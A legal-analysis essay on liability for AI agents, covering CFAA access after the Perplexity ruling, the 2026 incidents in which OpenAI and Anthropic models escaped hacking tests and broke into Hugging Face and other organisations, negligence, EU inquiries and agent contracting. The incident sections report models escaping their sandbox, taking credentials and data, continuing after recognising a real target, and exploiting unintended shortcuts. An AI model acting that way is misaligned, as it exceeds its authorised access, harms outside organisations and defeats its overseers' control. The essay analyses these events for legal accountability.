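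The comparison is weaker for an AI agent than for a VPN or a recorder. A VPN passes on the customer's own requests, and a recorder records the programme the customer picked. A remote shopping agent runs on the developer's computers, uses a login the developer now holds, and decides which pages to open and what to type. A court that considered both contact and control would probably find that the developer was accessing the shop's website.

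This distinction is odd from the shop's point of view, because its server receives the same order for the same headphones in both cases, and the same AI model may have chosen every click. The developer can avoid most of its CFAA risk by moving the browser onto the customer's device. Customers benefit because they no longer have to hand over their passwords, but the agent becomes harder for the shop to detect.

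### When does the toolmaker become the actor?

Goldman mainly objects that the opinion tells courts to look closely at how a developer helps its users but not how much help is too much. A developer that crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line" becomes the legally relevant actor. He expects inconsistent decisions and high legal costs. He also recalls Ticketmaster's successful suit against RMG, a company that supplied ticket brokers with buying software, and asks whether Amazon might likewise win against Perplexity on grounds other than the CFAA.

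The objection seems right, and the two factors the court mentioned, autonomy and control, make the line harder to draw because they can support different conclusions. The judges stressed that the Assistant cannot work wholly independently, since it needs both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers. Suppose a later version takes one instruction, "keep the office stocked with headphones", and then shops for six months. It is harder to say that the user accesses the shop's site each time, as she may be asleep or on holiday. That does not mean the developer does, since nobody at the company picked the shop or knows about the visits. Greater autonomy weakens the user's connection to the access without necessarily strengthening the developer's. If neither counts as accessing the site, the CFAA applies to nobody, because the court has already held that the software is not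 a person.

Amazon would resolve this uncertainty by making the developer responsible for whatever its product does in a customer's account after a warning. That rule would be clear, but it would also let a dominant shop decide which browsers its customers may use, under threat of criminal penalties. EFF and the ACLU object to it for that reason. In its appeal, Perplexity similarly accused Amazon of trying to stifle its AI rivals (Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*).

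### Is the user now exposed?

The judges worried that Amazon's theory would expose users to prosecution as Perplexity's helpers. But under their holding, the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, so Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue users under the CFAA or the California statute.

An ordinary shopper faces little risk under the CFAA. She has a valid account, and Amazon sent its letters to Perplexity, not to her. Under *Power Ventures*, breaking a site's terms of use is not enough for liability. A ban on shopping with an agent also resembles the limits on purpose that the Supreme Court refused to enforce through the CFAA in *Van Buren*, because in both cases the person is allowed into the account but breaks a rule about how to use it. A single shopper is unlikely to cause the $5,000 of loss that a civil suit requires. Prosecutors do not have to show that loss, but they would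 have to explain why the rule of lenity, which helped Perplexity, should not help its customers.

The risk grows if the shop closes the user's account or writes to tell her that she may no longer enter the site. If she then sends an agent in with a new login, she is in much the same position as Power Ventures after Facebook's letter. The law is unsettled on whether a shop can withdraw permission only for visits by agents and still let her shop by hand. The risk is more serious for businesses than for consumers, because a company that sends hundreds of agents to one supplier's site is easy to identify and write to, and the cost of investigating its visits could well exceed $5,000.

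Most people are more likely to face liability under a site's terms of use, which footnote 5 expressly preserves. Goldman is uneasy about this too. If sites put up more contractual barriers, people could incur serious liability while browsing normally, just for not checking whether each site allowed it. On the other hand, Amazon made its wishes plain, and he asks why the law should not back them. He recognizes that site operators need some power to exclude hostile visitors and that they will claim more than they need, and he doesn't think the case offers an easy way to give them only the power they need.

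## Who answers when an agent breaks into a system on its own?

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into the computers of outside organisations during tests of hacking ability. No human had asked for the intrusions or picked the targets, whereas Perplexity's Assistant visited Amazon because customers asked it to. Each company was both the developer and the user of its agents, which did not act through a customer's browser. It is therefore easier than in Amazon's case to identify who accessed the computers, but much harder to establish whether anyone intended to.

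### The intrusions at Hugging Face and three other organisations

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had entered part of its internal systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) said the agent was its own. OpenAI had been running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It had made the models less likely to refuse such work so that it could measure the most they could do. The models got out of the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the exercises, broke in and took them.

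According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI's team and called it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". The company stayed on friendly terms with OpenAI, and other parties brought the lawsuits that followed.

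OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30 it reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, first in April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, they did have access. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

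At one company, the models took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. They also took credentials from a security firm and compromised a third organisation's web application. On July 27, Anthropic notified the two victims it could reach, neither of which had noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third when it published.

The three Claude models responded differently to signs that a target was real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, identified the system as real in its written reasoning but continued, while the newest, a research model, stopped. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compares these incidents with a UK government test in which an agent deceived real people. It thinks such reasoning records may bear on foreseeability and supervision but do not settle legal intent. That seems right, since software has no guilty mind in law, and its reasoning log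 is mainly evidence of what a developer watching it could have seen.

### Did anyone "intentionally" access Hugging Face?

OpenAI has said publicly that its models got into Hugging Face's production systems and took data, so intent is the only element of the basic CFAA offence in real doubt here.

Laurie Voss, a software developer, goes through the possible defendants in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (2026). The Ninth Circuit held in Amazon's case that an AI assistant is a tool and not a person under the statute, so its purposes cannot make it an offender, although one commentator had treated the models as having the necessary intent. A company forms intentions through its people, and nobody at OpenAI told the models to enter Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff did not link their models to the break-in until July 20.

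In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, argue that a prosecutor could get around this by using a part of the CFAA that punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and some link to the outside world could be reckless. But recklessness in this offence concerns the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Voss notes that all the versions of the offence that might apply require intentional access.

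Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court allowed a CFAA claim over a remote software update that accidentally damaged a car. Porsche meant to send the update to its customers' cars, whereas OpenAI did not mean to reach Hugging Face.

#### The Morris worm

The closest older case concerns Robert Morris, a graduate student who in November 1988 released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, but it multiplied much faster than he expected, and university and military machines slowed down or crashed. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the harm. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the access but not the damage.

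Under the decision, an AI company isn't excused because it meant no harm, and it probably doesn't help that the program chose the individual machines, because Morris had not chosen his either. However, Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI set its models to attack targets inside its own test environment, and Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access. The appeals court also relied on the fact that Congress had replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986 so that the offence would not cover people who stumble into someone else's files. A company whose test reaches outside systems by mistake looks more like those people than like Morris.

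#### Warnings that OpenAI missed

Prosecutors would do better to argue that OpenAI had been warned. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains that courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, and that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could make a prosecution easier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. On July 5 the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity had caused an outage. Its security team closed the routes it knew of, and the hacking tests resumed. The intrusion at Hugging Face began within a week.

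Even so, wilful blindness is a demanding standard. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning it. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not grasped what the other team had seen. That sounds like poor communication, although documents that emerge in a lawsuit could show otherwise. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, says other companies will find it harder to claim they could not have foreseen such harm. It also identifies a possible gap in British law, because the basic hacking offence requires intent to secure unauthorised access.

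#### Why commentators doubt there will be a prosecution

Mike Masnick writes in *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might.* (2026), on the blog Techdirt, that most commentators doubt prosecutors will bring charges, mainly because of the lack of intent. He adds that the intrusions did little real damage compared with the Morris worm. He also quotes a TechCrunch report that an attack on critical infrastructure would have made an easier case, and that the Justice Department might be more eager to charge a Chinese developer than an American one. These last points concern prosecutors' choices, which can change.

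An executive order of June 2 directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases in which people use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues treat the order as raising the risk for AI companies. But the order covers only access that is already illegal, so it doesn't resolve cases where no person had the required intent.

Voss compares the case with one in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, although the company had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but no one at OpenAI had an equivalent role.

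### What could the victims claim?

A civil CFAA claim depends on a violation of the same statute, so a victim who sues faces the same problem of proving intent. Hugging Face would have no trouble proving the required $5,000 in losses, which Ryanair could not do, because it paid for forensic work and rebuilt machines.

California's CDAFA is more promising, because knowingly accessing a system, or knowingly causing the access, is enough. On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under the CDAFA in San Francisco (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*) and wants the court to prevent further hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

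LASST has two problems. First, knowing that agents have escaped onto the internet is not the same as knowing that they will enter Hugging Face, though a court may not require a named target. Second, the CDAFA gives its own civil claim to the owner or lessee of the computers or data. LASST is neither, so OpenAI will probably dispute LASST's right to sue at all.

California sued OpenAI over the same attack in November. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" the company, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). A state can generally enforce its own laws without having been a victim.

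#### What AB 316 changes

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026 and is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. In civil suits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Air Canada tried a simpler form of this argument when it blamed its chatbot.

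If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, OpenAI could not avoid liability by arguing that the models acted on their own. It could still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the intrusion, or that Hugging Face's weak security contributed, because AB 316 preserves defences based on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Hugging Face would also have to prove every element of its claim.

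AB 316 helps plaintiffs least when a claim requires a state of mind. A defendant can probably still argue that none of its people knew what the AI was doing, because that disputes the plaintiff's proof of knowledge instead of blaming the AI. The complaint argues that OpenAI "is both the developer and deployer of the AI" and is "thus responsible". This overstates AB 316, which removes a defense but does not create a duty. The statute also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which is a problem for a nonprofit that was not hacked itself.

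#### Negligence

Negligence does not require intent, so it suits these cases better than hacking law does. The victim must show that the company was careless, that the harm was foreseeable, that the company owed the victim a duty of care, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

The standard of care for hacking tests is still unsettled. OpenAI's defenders compare its reduced safeguards to taking the brakes off a car for a crash test, which Voss calls the best argument against a claim of recklessness. The comparison is weaker against a claim of negligence, because a careful tester also makes sure the car stays on the track. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run them on these tests. It later concluded that the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached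 Hugging Face. This may be the most damaging fact in OpenAI's account, because it could have used the monitors and still measured what the models could do.

Anthropic also risks liability, since it says that checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the logs in real time could have prevented its incidents. It may be able to pass some of the blame to Irregular.

A break-in also looks more foreseeable for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Voss points to a May paper on ExploitGym, co-written by OpenAI staff, in which an earlier model, GPT-5.5, captured 210 of the secret codes that mark success, but 90 did not count because the model had used a different weakness from the assigned one. This is decent evidence that such models look for shortcuts, but weaker evidence that they would attack an outside company. The forbidden internet access in May and June is much closer to what happened.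 Anthropic's first incident took place in April, before any of this was public.

Duty and loss may be the hardest elements to prove. In negligence cases, American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury or property damage. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost income because of a gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face would argue that the agents damaged its servers and data, but courts disagree on whether harm to data counts as property damage. The two companies that noticed nothing until Anthropic told them may have little loss beyond the cost of cleaning up.

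#### Liability without fault

If a human employee had hacked Hugging Face to do well in an internal test, OpenAI would probably be liable as the employer even if it had forbidden the method. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose views Voss reports, illustrates the limits of an employer's liability with a nightclub, which is liable when its bouncer is too rough at the door but not when he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's models resemble the rough bouncer, since they were pursuing the goal the company had set. But Weil accepts the usual objection that models are not employees, and he would instead hold developers strictly liable, as the law already does for blasting with explosives, which is dangerous however careful people are. No court has yet applied that rule to AI development.

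### The European Commission's inquiries

The EU is handling the incidents under the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, gained enforcement powers on August 2. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the intrusions because the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

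On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission wants to know more about the breaches and whether they affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

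The companies' best defence is an exemption in Article 2(8) of the Act for research, testing and development that takes place before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as the company putting it into service. A Commission official replied that the Office will not police testing as such, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in Hugging Face's case. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both arguments and adds that the Commission compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

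Scannell's reading fits the text better, at least for the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation, and these tests reached the real world by mistake. The exemption is weaker for any model a company was already offering in the EU at the time. Klonick, a law professor, points out that most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover what companies do with models internally, which is where these failures occurred.

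American regulators do not depend on that exemption. On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents, Axios reported.

### When an ordinary request ends in a hack

An agent given a harmless task can also break into a system. In Australia, a man asked an AI agent to find him a place in a full fitness class, and it allegedly broke into the booking system and pushed out another customer (Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026)).

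If the agent ran in the user's own browser, the reasoning in Amazon's case suggests that the user accessed the booking system. He would still lack the intent that the CFAA requires, because he wanted a place in a class and had no reason to expect a break-in. Alston & Bird distinguish him from a user who orders a hack, whose own intent makes him guilty whatever tool he uses. When the instruction is vague, they think the outcome depends on whether the intrusion was a foreseeable result of giving that task to that agent. A security company that tells a hacking agent to "get the data" is at greater legal risk than a user who asks an agent to book a class. That user's risk would also increase if he saw what the agent had done and sent it back the following week.

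It would also be hard to show that he was negligent, since he could not see inside the agent or test it. His request had nothing to do with hacking, while OpenAI and Anthropic had told their models to hack something and could watch them do it. The booking company would do better to pursue the agent's developer. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claims that an agent was defectively designed, for example because it did not ask for human approval before high-stakes steps, or that its developer failed to warn of the risk. Those claims fit products supplied to customers, but fit internal tests poorly.

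The AI Act's research exemption does not protect a developer whose model is already on the EU market. The Commission could therefore question the maker of a shopping or booking agent about a minor hack in Europe more easily than it could question OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident. The Commission's fines would not compensate the booking company or the person who lost a place in the class.

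## Can an agent make a binding contract for its user?

Most shopping agents log in with the customer's permission, fill a cart and pay. In the United States, the purchase then normally binds the customer, under rules that state and federal legislators wrote around 2000 for programs such as automatic stock-reordering systems. These rules work fairly well when an AI agent does what its user asked, but they are much less clear about who pays when it orders the wrong thing.

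### The American statutes

The main legal text on this question is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for state legislatures. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under § 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, such as a shop clerk in a chat window. The Massachusetts version of § 14, *Automated transactions; contracts*, has nearly the same wording.

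Under UETA, an electronic agent is any program or automated tool that can start a transaction or answer an electronic message without a person reviewing each step. This covers very simple software. The drafters' examples are an online bookseller's ordering system and a car maker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer. So when an AI agent buys headphones online, the shop's checkout system is also an electronic agent.

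The drafters call an electronic agent a "tool" with "no independent volition of its own" and treat what it does as the act of the person using it (§ 9). Despite its name, it is not an agent in the sense of agency law. The intention a contract requires comes from the user's decision to program and use the machine. A user therefore can't get out of an order by saying she never saw it.

The drafters foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They suggested that courts could then interpret the definition to take account of this, but did not explain how. A court could keep treating such a program as a tool, or borrow rules from the law on human agents.

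The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is narrower. Under § 101(h) (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* in the U.S. Code), a contract cannot be invalidated solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves the question of attribution to other law. E-SIGN matters most in New York, which has not adopted UETA, because states that adopt UETA's uniform text may use it to replace E-SIGN's general rules.

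Both statutes prevent a contract from being rejected solely because a machine made it. UETA's drafters stressed that the act was not "a general contracting statute", and it leaves the contract's terms (§ 14) and most mistakes to ordinary law.

### The user wants 10 and the agent orders 100

Suppose a woman asks her agent to order 10 pairs of headphones for her office at $150 each, for a total of $1,500. The agent orders 100 pairs, and the shop's server automatically accepts the $15,000 order. If she has to pay for all 100 pairs and can resell the extra 90 for $100 each, she loses $4,500. If the shop has to take the extra pairs back, it pays for shipping and handling and may lose sales in the meantime.

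| Rule | What it depends on | Who bears the loss on the extra 90 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority, by analogy | What the user told the agent | The shop, unless another rule binds the user |
| Apparent authority, by analogy | What the user led the shop to believe | The user, if she gave the shop reason to expect such orders |
| UETA §§ 9 and 14 | Whose tool placed the order | The user |
| Unilateral mistake | Mainly whether the shop had reason to know of the error | The shop if it had, and otherwise usually the user |
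| UETA § 10 | Whether the shop skipped an agreed check | The shop if it did; otherwise the law of mistake decides |

#### Authority

If she had sent a human assistant, agency law would be a natural place to look. Actual authority comes from what an employer tells the assistant, so an assistant told to buy 10 pairs has no actual authority to buy 100. Apparent authority comes from what the employer leads the shop to believe. If she had introduced him as her buyer and paid for his earlier large orders, she would have to pay for this one too, and could then try to recover the money from him. If she had done nothing like that, the shop could claim only against the assistant, because someone who acts for another person implicitly promises that he has the authority to do so.

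Software can't make that promise or pay damages. Apparent authority also fits badly when the shop doesn't know an agent is involved, as when a local agent uses the customer's own browser. The shop thinks the customer placed the order herself, so it has no beliefs about an agent's authority.

A court that follows UETA can avoid these problems by treating the order as hers. Her instruction to buy 10 then doesn't matter to the shop, because contract law generally looks at what the other side could reasonably understand from the order. Even under agency law, she would probably lose if she discovered the error and kept all 100 pairs, since a principal can approve an unauthorized deal afterwards.

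#### Mistake

Her better argument is unilateral mistake, meaning a mistake by only one party. American courts can let her cancel if the mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract and seriously affected the bargain, and if she had not accepted the risk of it. She must also show that the shop caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

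She would probably find it hardest to show that the shop knew about the error. If she had bought only one cable there in five years, a clerk who saw an order for 100 headphones might well have phoned her. A server that accepts any order with a valid card wouldn't have flagged it, and UETA has no rule on whether a court should consider what a clerk would have noticed. The shop might also argue that she took the risk by letting software buy for her without a limit on quantity. She has a better chance if she reports the error before the shop ships anything, because cancelling then costs the shop little.

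#### Does UETA § 10 help?

Section 10 covers errors in electronic orders. It lets an individual cancel after making an error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", if the other side's system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, return the goods as the shop reasonably instructs, and have gained no benefit from them. This would help the user if she had typed 100 into the shop's order form herself.

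The rule doesn't help a user whose own agent gets a number wrong. The drafters say in their comments that it covers only human error, and that a program's error is a "system error" governed by the law of mistake. In their example, a buyer's computer changes an order from 100 widgets to 1,000, and the buyer gets no special right to cancel. The rule protects only individuals, so a company cannot use it.

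The drafters wanted to encourage shops to show a confirmation screen, and a shop that shows one loses nothing under this rule if a human buyer mistypes. But an agent can click through the screen without anyone reading it, so the screen may not catch an agent's error.

Another part of § 10 applies when both sides have agreed to use a security procedure to detect errors. If only one side follows it, and it would have caught the error, that side can cancel. Suppose she and the shop had agreed that any order above 20 pairs needed a code sent to her phone, and the shop shipped 100 pairs without asking for one. She could then return them. Few online shoppers have such an agreement, though businesses could easily include one in a supply contract.

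For consumers, a shop's returns policy will often matter more than any of these doctrines. In the EU, a consumer can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so the right covers an agent's error as well as a change of mind. Businesses do not have that right.

If the shop is legally entitled to keep the money, the user can still try to recover it from the developer. Whether she succeeds depends partly on the developer's terms and on whether the product gave her a real opportunity to check the order.

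### Whose knowledge counts when nobody was watching?

In the headphone case, a claim of unilateral mistake depends largely on what the shop knew, but the shop's server accepted the order while nobody there was watching. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), where programs had traded with each other.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2, a trading firm, traded using its own software. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of the orders other customers could trade against. Orders became scarce. The exchange's system then calculated that two customers trading with borrowed money might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available.

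That price came from B2C2's software. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the market was empty. This was about 250 times the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void because its two customers had wrongly believed they were buying at roughly the market price, and B2C2 had known that anyone who paid so much must be mistaken. The majority rejected this because, in their view, the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

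They also held that B2C2 lacked the necessary knowledge. Because the programs had only done what people had set them to do, the judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time of programming until the contract was formed. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept his price, and had acted to take advantage of that. They found that he had not. The majority added that someone who learns of an error later and keeps the program running to profit from it cannot rely on having been innocent at the start.

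*Algorithmic Contracts*, a Singapore Law Review comment on the case, describes the view of the dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance. He would have set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen an obvious and fundamental error, whenever the error arose. The woman with 100 headphones would have a better chance under his test. She would probably lose under the majority's test, because the person who programmed the shop's checkout had no reason to think that every large order was a mistake.

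The test is harder to apply when an AI agent takes advantage of someone else's error. Suppose the shop lists the headphones at $1.50 by accident, and an agent told to "find a good deal" buys 100 pairs. The majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the judges could work backwards from a trade to why a person had programmed it. An AI agent may respond differently to the same request, and its developer has probably never thought about the price of these headphones. The user may not know about the purchase until the parcels arrive.

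The agent's written reasoning might show that it had identified the price as an error. A court could treat this as the user's knowledge, since she chose to use the agent, or decide that no person knew. Mance's test seems better suited to AI agents because it doesn't require anyone to have known at the time, but it could leave traders less sure that an automated deal was final.

### Proposed rules for automated contracts

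#### The UNCITRAL model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Unlike UETA, it expressly covers non-deterministic systems, whose output nobody can predict exactly.

Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to whoever the parties have agreed on or, if there is no agreement, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result does not change this. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors that can help identify the user, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. It describes such systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality", but it does not displace the law of agency.

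The optional Article 8 would help our headphone buyer. The shop could not rely on an order that she could not reasonably have expected, if it knew or should have known that she did not expect it. As in the American law of mistake, she would have to show that the shop should have been suspicious, but she would not have to show that her mistake concerned a basic assumption or that she had not taken on the risk. The shop could exclude the article in its terms, because the article applies "unless otherwise agreed by the parties".

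The drafters considered a separate rule that would have let courts infer a person's intention or knowledge from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, which is close to the reasoning in *Quoine*. They left it out because national laws and the possible situations vary so much, and judges still decide the question.

The model law imposes no special duty on users to supervise the software, but they bear the risk of what it does. Under Article 10, they normally cannot excuse a breach of the law merely by saying that the software acted automatically. The model law does not regulate the relationship between users and the companies that supply the software, so any claim against a developer depends on other law.

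#### The European Law Institute's rules

The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent organisation that proposes improvements to European law, pays more attention to the developer. In May 2025 it published the *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, which cover AI applications that help consumers make contracts. The rules set design requirements for these assistants and govern their supply. They also deal with the supplier's liability to third parties, which might include a shop that an assistant has harmed. A business's duties depend on its size.

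*ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, ELI's account of a seminar on the rules, distinguishes the consumer's contract with the supplier of the assistant from her contract with the business the assistant helps her buy from. Article 6 of the rules preserves the consumer's control. UNCITRAL's text mainly allocates the consequences of an unwanted order, while ELI's also tries to prevent such orders through the assistant's design. ELI's approach seems fairer to consumers, who can't test the software themselves.

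ELI's rules are not law either, but some companies may adopt similar terms by contract before any legislature acts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) draws on both texts, though ELI had not approved the May draft. A related project with UNCITRAL, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, also covers consumers and runs until March 2027.

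Courts and law commissions have given little guidance on when an AI agent's order binds its user. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity concerned access to Amazon's computers and did not decide this question. A July 2025 discussion paper on AI from the Law Commission of England and Wales considered liability gaps and legal personality for AI systems, but proposed no reforms.

### What does a record of consent prove?

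Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if the shop could see what the user had asked for. Today a user may write a budget into the agent's instructions, where the shop can't read it and the agent may fail to follow it. South and colleagues propose a cryptographically signed digital credential that identifies the user and the agent and sets out what the agent may do. A shop could check this credential before accepting an order, and payment services could enforce a spending limit.

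Payment companies have started to use similar records. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses records called mandates. If the user is present, she signs the exact contents and price of the cart. If she wants the agent to buy later without her, she signs the conditions in advance.

How much the record helps depends on what it contains and who checks it. If the woman signed a mandate for up to 10 pairs and $1,500, and the shop read it but still accepted an order for 100, it had reason to know of the error. If she and the shop had agreed to use the mandate to catch errors, she might also be able to cancel the order under UETA § 10. A limit the shop never received helps her much less, although it could still support a claim against the developer.

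A vaguer mandate could hurt her. If she signed "restock the office with headphones, up to $20,000", the order for 100 pairs would fall within the limit, and the shop could use her signature as evidence against her. The record can show who signed and what limits she set, but not that the agent understood what she wanted. Consent to a payment also does not settle whether she accepted the shop's terms of use.

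US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, but that protection doesn't cover charges by someone with actual or apparent authority to use the card. A user who gave an agent her card to shop with will have difficulty arguing that a charge was unauthorized just because it was ten times too large.

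## Do a website's terms of use bind agents, users and developers?

If a shop's terms of use forbid orders placed by agents, the shop can object to such an order even when the agent bought exactly the headphones its user wanted. This objection has mattered more since the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity, because the judges noted in footnote 5 that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) suggests that companies may now rely more on their contracts with users. A company can prove breach of contract without showing intrusion or guilty intent, but it must show that a contract was formed, and many websites present their terms in ways that American courts do not accept as forming one.

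### How a visitor accepts terms

In American contract law, it usually doesn't matter whether a person read the terms, but she must have had reasonable notice of them and done something that showed agreement. Ticking a box marked "I agree" next to the terms, which lawyers call clickwrap, nearly always meets both requirements.

Other sites put a link at the bottom of each page and declare that anyone who uses the site accepts the terms, which is known as browsewrap. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014) the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce such terms against a customer whose tablet order the bookseller had cancelled. The link was on every page, close to the checkout buttons, but nothing prompted him to open it. Many shops now put a line beside the order button, such as "By placing your order, you agree to our terms." In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022) the same court held that such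 a line binds the customer only if it is reasonably conspicuous and the click clearly signals agreement. The notice in that case was in tiny grey type and failed the test.

A visitor who knows a website's terms can less easily deny having agreed to them. Verio, a web-hosting firm, used a robot to query Register.com every day for the contact details of people who had just registered a domain name. Register.com's terms appeared only after each query, so Verio argued that it had never agreed to them. In 2004 the federal appeals court in New York compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand and sees the price only on the way out. That person may have an excuse the first time, but not after coming back every day.

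| How the shop presents its terms | A person shopping by hand | A user whose agent is shopping | A developer with no account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box to tick | Accepts by ticking it | Probably accepts, because the tick counts as hers | Does not accept for itself |
| A line beside the order button | Accepts if the line is easy to see | Uncertain, because she never saw the line | Does not accept for itself |
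| A link at the foot of the page | Usually does not accept | Usually does not accept | Usually does not accept |
| A letter setting out the terms | Probably accepts by carrying on | Probably accepts if she got the letter and sends the agent again | May accept if its own computers keep visiting |

The table covers shoppers without an account. A customer who has one normally accepted the terms when she opened it, so her agent's later clicks matter little to whether the terms bind her.

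### When the agent clicks "I agree"

Suppose the agent finds the headphones at a shop its user has never heard of and checks out as a guest. UETA § 14 lets an electronic agent form a contract for her even though she saw nothing, so the agent's ticking of the box legally counts as her own act. UETA does not address whether she also had notice of the terms, and the case law on notice concerns what a human would see. Judges look at font size, colour and the link's position on the page, but software that reads the page's text takes in grey eight-point type as easily as a headline. A court could therefore find either that the user had better notice through her agent than any human shopper would have, or that no person had notice.

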